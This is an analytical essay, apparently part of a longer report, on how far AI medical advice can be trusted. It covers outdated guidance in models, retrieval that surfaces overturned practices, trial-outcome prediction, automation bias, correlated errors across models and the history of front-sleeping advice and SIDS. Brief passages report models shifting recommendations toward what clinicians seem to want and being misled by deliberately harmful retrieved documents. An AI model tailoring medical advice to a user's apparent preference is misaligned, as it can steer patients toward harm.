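The failure rates so far come from experts' recommendations. How well they apply to AI depends largely on why a recommendation fails. If a good study has already shown that a practice doesn't work, an AI system that finds the study can do better than a doctor who missed it. If nobody has done such a study, the system has little more to go on than the experts had.

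In tests from 2025 and 2026, recent models usually correctly identified whether medical guidance had changed, but they were only modestly able to predict what a treatment would do in a trial. The leading models outscored generalist doctors on written cases, although nobody has shown that the models' advice does less harm than the doctors' advice.

### What models retain of outdated findings

Cochrane often repeats a review when new evidence appears, so its reviews show how medical conclusions change. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected the reviews from 2000 to January 2024 and found 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once. They labeled each conclusion "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The label changed for 512 of the questions, a third of the total. In 2011, for example, reviewers could not tell whether long-term antibiotics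 prevented repeat urinary infections in children. By 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly.

Most of these changes were not reversals. The largest group, 237 questions, started with too little evidence and later got an answer. But 152 questions, or 10 percent of the 1,535 repeated questions, lost a verdict of "supported", the closest equivalent to a reversal.

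Eight language models answered the 512 questions without searching for anything. They gave the outdated verdict between 32 and 41 percent of the time, while random guessing among the three answers would give it 33 percent of the time. On the current verdicts, they scored between 26 and 35 on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100, and guessing would score about 33. The models apparently knew little about either the outdated or the current verdicts.

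There is better evidence that the models had learned older findings more thoroughly. Across all 16,501 reviews in the collection, the models' average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. Vladika and colleagues also searched the public training data of one model, OLMo 2, and found the titles of older reviews more often, probably because those titles had more time to spread across the web.

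The eight models came out between August 2023 and January 2025, and newer ones have done better on a similar test. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used 721 multiple-choice questions about points on which a clinical guideline had changed. The options were the current recommendation, the outdated one, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7 percent of the time, the outdated one 15.1 percent and one of the other two wrong answers 2.9 percent, so most of its wrong choices were outdated advice.

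Accuracy was lower for more recent guidelines, but it declined gradually instead of dropping at the date a model's training data ended. A model with a recent cutoff may therefore still miss recent changes.

Giving models the new guidance solves much, but not all, of the problem. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline for each of 1,709 revisions. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized the change 98.0 percent of the time and gave a clinically correct recommendation 91.6 percent of the time, but only 77.9 percent of its answers included everything that had changed.

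An incomplete answer might leave out which patients the new advice applies to, which may or may not be harmless. Two clinicians checked 300 answers from a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and found 144 incomplete, 61 of which they judged clinically wrong. When the small model was told to prioritize the new evidence, the share of answers that kept outdated content fell from 5.9 to 4.3 percent, but the answers did not become noticeably more complete.

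None of these three studies asked doctors the same questions. Doctors also miss changes in guidance, so the results show that models can be out of date, but not that they are more out of date than doctors.

### How retrieval can favor an overturned practice

Many medical AI tools supplement what a language model learned in training with retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the most relevant ones to base its answer on. The software usually measures relevance by how closely a document's words and meaning match the question. In *Behind the Magic* (Sensible Medicine, May 2026), the graduate student Alex Knapp points out that this measure ignores the quality and date of the evidence, and whether later research has contradicted it.

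Knapp's example is stents for stable angina. A stent is a small tube that holds a narrowed artery open, and stable angina is chest pain that comes on predictably with exertion. Opening the artery seemed obviously right until the COURAGE trial (2007) found that adding stents to drug treatment did not reduce deaths or heart attacks. The ISCHEMIA trial (2020) strengthened the case against routine stenting. But in the first years after COURAGE, most papers on the subject still favored stents, so a tool that searched by similarity would mostly have found favorable papers.

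Some made-up numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 papers match a question equally well, and 90 support the old practice while 10 report its reversal. If the tool picks five at random, it has a 58 percent chance of missing all 10, and less than a 1 percent chance of picking mostly papers that report the reversal. The model could then summarize its sources faithfully and still give the wrong answer. A tool that put current guidelines and large trials first would largely avoid the problem.

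Knapp's argument is plausible, but the main experiment cited for it supports it only weakly. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) asked five models standard patient questions about 1,476 Australian medicines and gave them research abstracts to answer from. These were either the five abstracts most similar to the question, the five that most contradicted the others, or the five that contradicted them least. They then compared the models' answers with official patient leaflets.

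Knapp reports that contradictory documents reduced accuracy by up to 20 percent. That figure refers to how many words an answer shared with the leaflet, which is a poor measure of whether the answer was correct. Javadi and colleagues give an average drop of 18.2 percent, but the scores in their results table work out to about 12 percent, ranging from 4 to 20 percent by model. Even the least contradictory abstracts lowered scores by about 9 percent compared with the most similar ones, so most of the drop probably came from using less relevant abstracts, and contradiction added only a little.

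The evidence that bad sources can mislead a model is stronger. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), three fairly small models correctly answered 86 to 95 percent of neutrally worded health questions with no documents, but only 58 to 64 percent with harmful documents. The experimenters chose those documents deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often a search would find them. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), an expert evaluation, found that the top passages from ordinary searches were often irrelevant and covered only 33 percent of the statements that a good answer needed.

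On the other hand, retrieval often helps. When Vladika and colleagues added the first abstract from a PubMed search to their questions about changed verdicts, F1 rose by 3 to 16 points in the five models they tried. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 general models with four commercial clinical tools that retrieve medical sources, and found that the clinical tools had the lowest rates of potentially severe error.

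Guan and colleagues came closest to testing Knapp's scenario when they gave models search tools for the questions about changed guidelines. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 79.7 to 85.3 percent with one set of tools and fell to 76.6 percent with another. In one failure, the search found the right guideline, but a web search added conflicting documents, and the model gave the wrong answer. A user therefore can't assume that a tool's answer reflects a reversal just because it cites sources. Users can check whether those sources include a recent guideline or large trial, and can ask the tool for studies that contradict its answer.

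### Whether a model can predict trial results

If an AI system could predict which treatments will fail, its advice might be better than the experts' even where no trial has been done. This ability is hard to test because a model can predict many trial results without any information about the treatment. The disease, the type of patient and the choice of comparison all give clues about how large a difference to expect.

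Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, found a way to separate these clues from knowledge of the treatment. The November 2026 study used registered trials whose results appeared in 2023 or later. For each of 878 comparisons from 655 trials, a model had to predict the difference in outcome rates between the treatment group and the comparison group. It made one prediction with the treatment named and another with the treatment hidden. Koyun then calculated what the name had added:

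Interventional skill = 1 − (mean squared error with the treatment shown ÷ mean squared error with it hidden)

The mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between predictions and results, so large misses count heavily. A skill of 0 means that knowing the treatment did not improve the predictions, a skill of 1 means that it removed all the error, and a negative skill means that it made the predictions worse.

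In the table, 100 percent is the error from always guessing the average result of earlier trials.

| Model | Error left, treatment hidden | Error left, treatment shown | Interventional skill (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 43% | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71% | 65% | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64% | 60% | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.15) |
| Statistical model trained on the registry | 70% | 79% | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.05) |

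Claude Sonnet 5, the frontier model in the test, removed 57 percent of the error when it knew the treatment and 46 percent when it did not. The remaining error was therefore 43 percent and 54 percent, which gives a skill of 1 − 43/54, or 0.20. The 57 percent figure alone would greatly overstate how much the model knew about drugs. For the two smaller language models, Koyun describes the skill as at the limit of detection, so it may be small or absent.

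The frontier model seemed to use the information sensibly. When Koyun swapped the treatment and comparison groups in a slightly more detailed version of the prompt, the predicted difference changed direction in 86 percent of cases. Naming an unrelated drug instead of the real one made the predictions worse than hiding the drug.

The score of 0.20 could be too low or too high. It may be too low because the remaining details partly reveal a drug even when its name is hidden. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly guessed the drug's class from those details 45 percent of the time, so the predictions made with the treatment hidden already benefited from some knowledge of it.

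The score may be too high if the model had seen some of the results during training. Koyun could not check this for Claude Sonnet 5, because none of the test trials was recent enough. Llama's skill was 0.01 on the 217 comparisons from trials that finished and reported after its training data ended, compared with 0.10 on the rest. Memorization could explain this gap, but the interval for the difference runs from −0.24 to 0.06, so it could easily be due to chance.

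Even if the 0.20 reflects real skill, it is not enough to replace a trial. Claude Sonnet 5's predictions were off by an average of 9.8 percentage points. In CAST, the drugs raised the death rate by 4.8 points, so an average error would be about twice that increase, although errors are probably smaller for outcomes as rare as death. Koyun argues against using such forecasts to shrink a trial's comparison group.

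Human experts may not do better. Koyun calls the accuracy of their forecasts modest too, citing one study of predictions for three neurology trials and another in which cancer researchers judged whether laboratory findings would hold up. The near-even record of new treatments in publicly funded trials is weak evidence either way, because it excludes the cases that experts find easy to predict.

The forecasts of government nudges discussed earlier were also too high, though people who worked in nudge units came much closer. Koyun did not ask human experts to predict the same 878 comparisons, so nobody knows whether a specialist would beat 0.20.

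### AI and clinicians on the same cases

Most AI advice concerns what to do for a particular patient. Wu and colleagues tested such advice on 100 cases based on real messages in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for help. Their latest tests date from April to June 2026. Physicians, mostly specialists, rated how far the benefits of each of 4,249 possible actions outweighed the harms. Recommending an inappropriate action was an error of commission, and leaving out an appropriate one was an error of omission. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians who rated the action agreed that it was.

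In one case, a patient with advanced melanoma wanted to continue an immunotherapy drug after a serious reaction to it. GPT-5.5 recommended canceling the next dose and involving the oncologist and an allergy specialist, and its answer was graded as having no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead cautiously, giving other drugs first to reduce the reaction. Wu and colleagues present that as the weaker answer.

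The best AI system made a potentially severe error in 2.9 percent of cases, and the worst in 24.6 percent. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37 percent of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice.

The team also asked 101 generalist physicians to write plans for six cases each. The physicians had no AI for two cases, GPT-5.4 for two, and any tools they liked for the other two. They scored higher with access to AI, but still below the leading models working alone. The score combines errors of commission and omission, and Wu and colleagues do not report a separate rate of severe error for the physicians. The leading models wrote better plans by the specialists' standards, but they may not have made fewer dangerous recommendations than the physicians.

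The scoring may also have favored the models. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the plan implied it without stating it. A doctor who routinely arranges follow-up visits might not write that down, while a model can easily list every step.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of simpler decisions, found the opposite kind of error. Models and physicians decided whether a patient could manage at home, needed a visit in person, or needed further medical resources. The physicians' decisions seldom risked harm or led to unnecessary care, but most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. The studies may differ because a model has many chances to omit something from an open-ended plan, but can answer yes too often when asked a yes-or-no question about whether to do more.

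*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated AI advice in African primary care. The study took place in 16 Kenyan clinics, according to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026). Evaluators found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses (7.8 percent) and considered 37 of these a major concern and 78 a minor one. Inappropriate medication was the most common problem, at 46.2 percent. Clinicians followed at least part of this advice in 67 of the 115 cases, but follow-up found that no patient had come to harm as a result.

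The same evaluators judged that 99 percent of the responses agreed with local guidelines. Only about 14 of roughly 1,470 responses did not, so at least 100 of the 115 potentially harmful responses must have agreed with the guidelines. Agreement with guidelines is therefore not enough to show that a response is safe. The evaluation does not report how often the clinicians' own plans would have been harmful, so there is no clinician rate to compare with the 7.8 percent.

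| Setting | AI result | Clinician result | Main type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specialist consultations | Potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases | Lower overall score than the leading models, no separate harm rate | Omission |
| Triage decisions | More unnecessary care than physicians recommended, for most models | Little harm or unnecessary care | Commission |
| Kenyan primary care | Potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of responses | No comparison | Commission (the 7.8% covers only active recommendations) |

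None of these rates can replace the 10 percent harm rate for established practices that researchers test, because these rates are shares of cases or responses, not of practices. A response can also be harmful by giving the wrong dose of a drug that works.

A more basic limitation is that experts decide what counts as a good answer in all of these tests, so the tests would miss any mistake the experts share. If a similar panel had graded an AI system in 1988, it might well have approved of flecainide for extra heartbeats. Only a comparison of patient outcomes could have revealed the error.

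AI systems and doctors seem to make some of the same mistakes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, some physicians worked without seeing the system's suggested diagnosis. The suggestion was wrong in 47 of their consultations, and in 19 of those (40 percent) the physicians made the same mistake. Some cases mislead doctors and AI systems alike, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two advisers whose errors are unrelated.

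### How far to move the starting rate

Reading more of the literature can help an adviser avoid practices that have already failed a good test. Suppose specialists dispute 100 practices. Forty of them do not work, and good trials have already shown this for 10 of those 40. An adviser who recommends all 100 will be wrong 40 percent of the time.

In the test by Guan and colleagues, GPT-5 chose outdated guidance over current guidance about 18 percent of the time. An AI system that did the same here would recommend about two of the 10 exposed practices, along with the other 90. It would be wrong for 32 of the 92 practices it recommended, or 35 percent. Perfect knowledge of the literature would lower that error rate only to 33 percent (30 of 90), because no trial has exposed the other 30 failures.

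The improvement depends on how many failures are already known. If good trials had exposed 30 of the 40, the same system would recommend about 15 practices that do not work and 60 that do, a failure rate of 20 percent. A well-informed specialist could get the same benefit, so the system's advantage is over advisers who have not kept up with the trials.

AI advice differs from expert advice in several other ways, and researchers have measured only some of them.

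| Feature of AI advice | Likely effect on the expert failure rate | Has anyone measured it? |
|---|---|---|
| Draws on more literature than one doctor can read | Lowers it where good evidence exists | Partly. Leading models outscored generalists on written cases |
| Can use new guidance as soon as it appears | Lowers it | Yes for models. GPT-5.6 Sol was clinically correct 91.6% of the time when given the update. No comparison with doctors |
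| Earns no fee for a procedure | Lowers it where fees encourage overuse | Not in these studies |
| Repeats outdated or biased literature | Raises it, or keeps it at the experts' level | Yes for outdated guidance, which GPT-5 chose 15.1% of the time. Not for other biases |
| Predicts the effects of untested treatments | Lowers it slightly | Yes, with a skill of 0.20, though memorization may explain part of it |
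| Recommends unnecessary care | Raises it | Yes, in triage decisions |
| Adapts to what the user seems to want | Could move it either way | Partly |
| Sounds too certain | Leaves it unchanged, but users may check less | Yes, for trial forecasts |

An AI system does not earn money from stents, but the company that sells it may have its own commercial interests. The system also learns from papers by people who profit from procedures, so financial motives can still influence the evidence behind its advice.

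An AI recommendation is less informative when the system tends to give the answer the user wants. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that clinicians' input can move a system's recommendations in either direction. As an invented example, suppose that a system asked a neutral question endorses 90 percent of practices that work and 60 percent of those that do not. Its endorsement has a likelihood ratio for failure of 60/90, or 0.67, which lowers a 40 percent chance of failure to 31 percent. If the user makes clear which answer they want, the system might endorse 98 percent of good practices and 90 percent of bad ones. The ratio is then 0.92, and the chance of failure falls only to 38 percent. Users should therefore ask without revealing a preference.

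The models were overconfident when Koyun asked them for ranges that should contain the true result 90 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 5's ranges contained it 70 percent of the time, and the smaller models' ranges did so 58 to 63 percent of the time. The quarter of Claude Sonnet 5's forecasts with the narrowest ranges missed by an average of 3.9 percentage points, compared with 9.8 points for all its forecasts. A user can therefore put more trust in forecasts with narrower ranges, but should treat every range as too narrow.

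Asking a model how strong the evidence is may not help much either. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 open-weight models to grade the evidence behind clinical claims on a four-level scale. The claims included 395 from the 2019 list of medical reversals. The models' stated grades were no better than chance. The test was hard because most of the correct grades came from an automatic ranking of individual trials, which even an expert could hardly guess from the claim alone. The study also left out the leading commercial models. Still, it is safer to look up the trials than to accept a model's grade.

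Together, these effects do not justify a large change to the starting rates. If an AI system repeats an established practice that specialists dispute, the estimates of 25 to 50 percent for failure and 10 percent for harm still apply. A user can move toward the lower end of the failure range if the system has found current guidelines and the user has checked them. If the system answered from memory, or the user steered it toward the answer, the user has no reason to go below the expert rate.

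The estimate for a treatment that the system proposed itself starts from the record of new treatments, adjusted for the lack of earlier testing. Suppose that gives a 45 percent chance of beating current care, and that a model is 1.5 times as likely to predict success for a treatment that works as for one that doesn't. A favorable prediction raises the chance to 55 percent. The 1.5 is a guess, because skill at predicting the effects of interventions does not convert directly into a likelihood ratio. It should be lower if the system chose the treatment with the best forecast from many candidates, since the best of many uncertain forecasts is usually too optimistic.

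## What changes when many people follow the same AI advice

A doctor with a mistaken belief harms only that doctor's patients, but an AI system can give the same bad advice to millions of people, and the expected harm grows with the number who follow it. Mistakes also no longer average out across advisers, and once nearly everyone follows the same advice, too few others remain for comparison. However, a company can correct one AI system much faster than a profession changes its habits, but only if somebody discovers the mistake.

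### The expected harm of a recommendation

The expected harm is a product of four terms:

Expected harm = people advised × chance the advice is harmful × share who follow it × harm to each

Suppose an AI system recommends an established practice to a million people. Nobody has a particular reason to doubt it, so the chance of net harm is about 6 percent. Half the people follow the advice, and if the practice is harmful, it kills one in every 1,000 of them. The expected number of deaths is 1,000,000 × 0.06 × 0.5 × 0.001, or 30. That average combines a 94 percent chance of no deaths with a 6 percent chance of 500.

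Benefits multiply in the same way, so a large audience is not in itself a reason to reject advice. It does make it more valuable to find out whether the advice works.

The first term should count only the people who would receive this recommendation, not everyone who uses the system. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) cites American Medical Association figures showing that more than 80 percent of doctors use AI, but only 39 percent use it to look up standards of care and 17 percent to help with diagnosis. The chance of harm depends on the evidence behind the recommendation. The harm to each person can range from losing less weight, as with activity trackers, to death, as in CAST.

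The third term is the share of people who follow the advice when it is harmful. If people can often recognize bad advice, this share will be lower than the share who follow the system's advice in general. The best evidence for this share comes from experiments that give people wrong advice on purpose.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues ran such an experiment in Pakistan in 2025, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each had six written cases to diagnose and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Half received correct suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. About 70 percent of each group consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician.

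The physicians who received flawed suggestions scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 8 to 20. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the others. If the errors affected only the three flawed cases, the wrong advice lowered first-choice accuracy in those cases by about 29 points.

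A mistaken colleague or a faulty laboratory report might have misled the physicians just as much, but no group in the trial received the same errors from another source. There was also no group without suggestions, so the 14 points include the help that the first group got from correct advice. The trial therefore doesn't show that AI is unusually persuasive. The expected-harm formula requires only that many physicians follow wrong advice. But if they would follow a wrong colleague just as readily, the additional danger from AI comes from how many people it reaches.

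Physicians may also keep following wrong advice after seeing evidence against it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to decide whether to give a drug to each of 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI system had labeled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as not very sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the physicians immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

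| | Recovered with drug | Recovered without drug | Correct rating | Rating for "highly sensitive" patients | Rating for the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (105 physicians) | 70% | 20% | 50 | 69.5 | 51 |
| Second experiment (118 physicians) | 70% | 70% | 0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the second experiment the drug did nothing, yet the physicians gave it to 78 percent of the patients with the "highly sensitive" label and rated it as fairly effective. One reason may be that they seldom saw what happened without it, since a physician who treats 78 percent of 30 patients leaves only six or seven untreated.

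This study has no comparison with a human adviser either, and the physicians could learn about the disease only from the AI and the outcomes. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the system could have been sensible in that position. The high ratings of a useless drug are harder to defend, since the physicians could have worked out the recovery rates by keeping count.

Experts can also trust AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same X-rays. The predictions made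 the radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain.

People without medical training seem easier to mislead. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people in which laypeople's accuracy in diagnosing skin conditions fell by about 21 percent when the AI gave a wrong answer with a fluent explanation. Physicians' accuracy held steady, but they deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own.

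Explanations can also help. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, found that explanations raised medical students' accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI's advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. On those figures, explanations raise accuracy on average if the advice is right more than 44 percent of the time, and in the experiment it was right 73 percent of the time.

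No single figure for the share of people who follow the advice fits all of these results. A range seems reasonable, from 30 percent for physicians who make their own diagnosis to 80 percent for people who rely on the system, though every study used test cases. In the example of a million people, that range gives 18 to 48 expected deaths.

### The arithmetic of shared error

A shared error is a mistake that many advisers, or many users of one adviser, make at the same time for the same reason. Suppose 1,000 people each consult a different adviser, and each adviser has a 10 percent chance of recommending a harmful option. If the advisers err independently, about 100 people will receive a harmful recommendation. The share of people who do will typically differ from 10 percent by about 1 percentage point (the standard deviation), and the chance that it exceeds 13 percent is only about one in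 a thousand.

If all 1,000 people consult the same adviser, there is a 90 percent chance that nobody gets the harmful option and a 10 percent chance that everybody does. The average share of people who get it is still 10 percent, but the standard deviation is 30 percentage points.

Most real situations fall between these extremes. If *n* advisers each have the same number of followers, then:

Standard deviation = 30 points × √[(1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation) ÷ *n*]

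The correlation is 0 if the advisers' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together.

| Advisers | Correlation of errors | Average share who get the harmful option | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent advisers | 0 | 10% | 1 point |
| 1,000 doctors with similar training | 0.2 | 10% | 13 points |
| Three independent AI systems | 0 | 10% | 17 points |
| Three AI systems with related errors | 0.56 | 10% | 25 points |
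| One AI system | – | 10% | 30 points |

The second row represents human experts more realistically than the first. Doctors read the same textbooks and journals, and in 1988 a patient with extra heartbeats could have heard the same bad advice from many cardiologists. The 0.2 is an assumption, the midpoint of the 0.1 to 0.3 range that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives for human forecasters. If it is about right, moving from many doctors to one AI system roughly doubles the spread rather than multiplying it by 30.

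The spread matters when doubling the size of a failure more than doubles the harm. Suppose the harmful option puts people in the hospital, and the local hospitals have 200 spare beds. With independent advisers, about 100 of the 1,000 people need a bed, and all get one. With a single adviser, usually nobody needs a bed, but one time in ten, all 1,000 do, and 800 go without.

If an AI system gives advice on 100 unrelated questions of equal importance, its mistakes partly average out, and the standard deviation of the average error is 3 points, compared with 30 for a single question. The danger is therefore greatest for the few recommendations that have far more at stake than the rest.

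### How often different models make the same mistake

Different AI systems make related errors, so using several of them does less to limit the spread of a mistake than it would if their errors were unrelated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

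Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the researchers' formula, *n* judges are equivalent to *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation) independent judges, so these three models are equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4.

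Correlated errors make a second opinion from another model much less useful. If two models are each wrong 8 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.64 percent of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong in about 5 percent of cases. When these two models agree, the chance that they are wrong is therefore about 5 percent, which is not far below the 8 percent for one model alone. With independent errors, it would be less than 1 percent.

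Adding weaker models can make a group more diverse without making it more accurate. A group of six leading models and five small ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the original three.

Judging responses is different from giving medical or legal advice, but tests in those fields also found many shared mistakes. Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026), in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, gave five models 100 questions in English and Turkish. The models were right 97.7 percent of the time. They missed five questions more than once, and on each of these every model that erred chose the same wrong option. Five questions are too few to estimate how often models share errors, but a second opinion would be most useful in such cases.

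*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with about 75 percent for the average model. A vote of 15 independent models with that average score would have been right on about 98 percent. The best single model scored 90.5 percent, so a user who could identify it would have done better to follow it than the vote. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, about the same as the 98.7 percent expected if 15 people guessed at random among four options.

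Some apparent agreement on wrong answers could come from mistakes in the answer key. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a set of numerical estimation questions. Removing the 5.5 percent of questions with suspect answers changed the models' shared error by only about 5 percent. The correlation between different models was 0.59, which makes 30 answers worth about 1.7 independent ones.

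Spiro found a higher correlation, 0.77, between the errors of three older models that forecast 568 events, but that figure probably overstates how much the models had in common. Each error is the difference between a forecast and what happened, so two forecasters who always said 50 percent would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro also looked for signs that the models' biases had spread to people on the forecasting site Metaculus and found none. However, the test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an influence as small as the one it estimated, and the site's forecasters were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models.

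Limited evidence suggests that models differ in their weaknesses. In *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek R1 both failed 7.6 percent of clinical tests overall. Gemini did better at recognizing rare diseases, and DeepSeek was less likely to fix on a misleading first impression. Each difference amounts to two failures in about 70 attempts, which could easily be chance.

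### Losing the comparison group

As a practice spreads, the comparison group shrinks and harm becomes harder to detect. Suppose again that a practice raises the death rate from 3 to 4 percent. If half the patients receive it, researchers need data on about 10,600 patients for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They need about 26,000 if 90 percent receive it and about 230,000 if 99 percent do, and no number is enough if everyone does.

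These figures assume that people receive the practice at random. In ordinary life, as with hormone therapy, those who receive it may differ in other ways from those who don't. The few who ignore advice that almost everyone follows may be poorer or sicker, which could raise their death rate and hide the harm to everyone else. Researchers can still compare death rates before and after the advice spread, but other causes of death change over the same years.

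### The advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts

The best-documented case of this problem is the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts, a position that raises the risk of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the unexplained death of an apparently healthy baby. In *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005) traced the advice through 83 texts on infant care and compared it with the research available at the time.

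An early warning came in 1944, when a New York pathologist noted that two thirds of the babies who had apparently suffocated were lying face down. A short-lived health campaign then told parents to avoid that position. The next year a pediatrician rejected suffocation as the explanation after finding that covering babies' faces with blankets did not lower the oxygen they breathed, though a rubber sheet did.

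From the mid-1950s, many books recommended putting babies to sleep on their fronts. The American pediatrician Benjamin Spock recommended the back in the 1955 edition of his guide and the front in 1956. He later argued that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit and might develop a flattened head. His book sold about 50 million copies between the 1950s and the 1990s, according to *How to review and assess a systematic review and meta-analysis article*. Nobody had tested the advice. Gilbert and colleagues found no clear evidence that babies on their backs inhaled vomit more often, though babies who slept on their fronts did have rounder heads in the short term.

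By 1970, two studies had compared babies who died of SIDS with healthy babies from the same area. Their combined results showed that the odds of SIDS were 2.9 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 7.5, but nobody combined them at the time. The next study appeared in 1986, and books kept recommending front sleeping until 1988. Britain's national campaign to put babies to sleep on their backs began in 1991.

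It is debatable whether the evidence in 1970 was strong enough to change the advice. There were only two studies, the confidence interval was wide, and the comparison between the front and all other positions did not become statistically significant until 1986. One study found a significant result for the baby's usual position but not for the position in which the baby was found. Gilbert and colleagues reply that the evidence should have prompted more research even if it was too weak to change the advice. Their case is stronger because the advice itself rested only on theory, and turning a baby over takes little effort.

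After the campaigns, SIDS fell by 50 to 70 percent in many countries. Gilbert and colleagues estimate 11,000 excess deaths in England and Wales from 1974 to 1991, and at least 50,000 in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia. They call the England and Wales figure crude because it assumes that without the advice the death rate would have been 0.6 per 1,000 births throughout, as it was in the year after the campaign.

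The expected-harm formula shows how a small risk caused so many deaths. If sleeping on the front triples a risk of 0.6 deaths per 1,000 babies, it adds 1.2 deaths per 1,000. We now know the advice was harmful, so the probability of harm is 1. If half of 1,000,000 families follow the advice, the expected harm is 1,000,000 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.0012, or 600 deaths. A doctor with 100 babies who sleep on their fronts would probably see none of those deaths.

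The spread of the advice also made its harm harder to detect. In studies from before the advice changed, the odds of SIDS were about 3 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, but in later studies they were 6.9 times as high. Gilbert and colleagues attribute much of the difference to a "healthy adopter" effect, in which families who follow health advice tend to have a lower risk of SIDS anyway. While the official advice was to use the front, these families made front sleeping look safer than it was. When the advice changed, they switched to the back, which made front sleeping look more dangerous than it was. Parents' inaccurate reports of how their babies had slept may also have contributed to the difference.

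In a study in southern California from 1989 to 1992, 67 percent of the babies who died usually slept on their fronts, as did 68 percent of the healthy babies. The study matched babies by birth date and hospital, so their parents had probably heard the same advice. If a whole community follows the same advice, such a study can find no difference even when sleeping on the front causes deaths.

An earlier American researcher found that 85 percent of babies who died of SIDS were on their fronts. He had no comparison group, and dismissed the finding by asserting, without data, that the same was true of other babies. National statistics held another hint. SIDS rates stayed about the same while other infant deaths fell, according to The Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026). British experts attributed the rise in recorded SIDS to doctors relabeling deaths from other causes as SIDS.

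### When a central adviser can find and correct harm sooner

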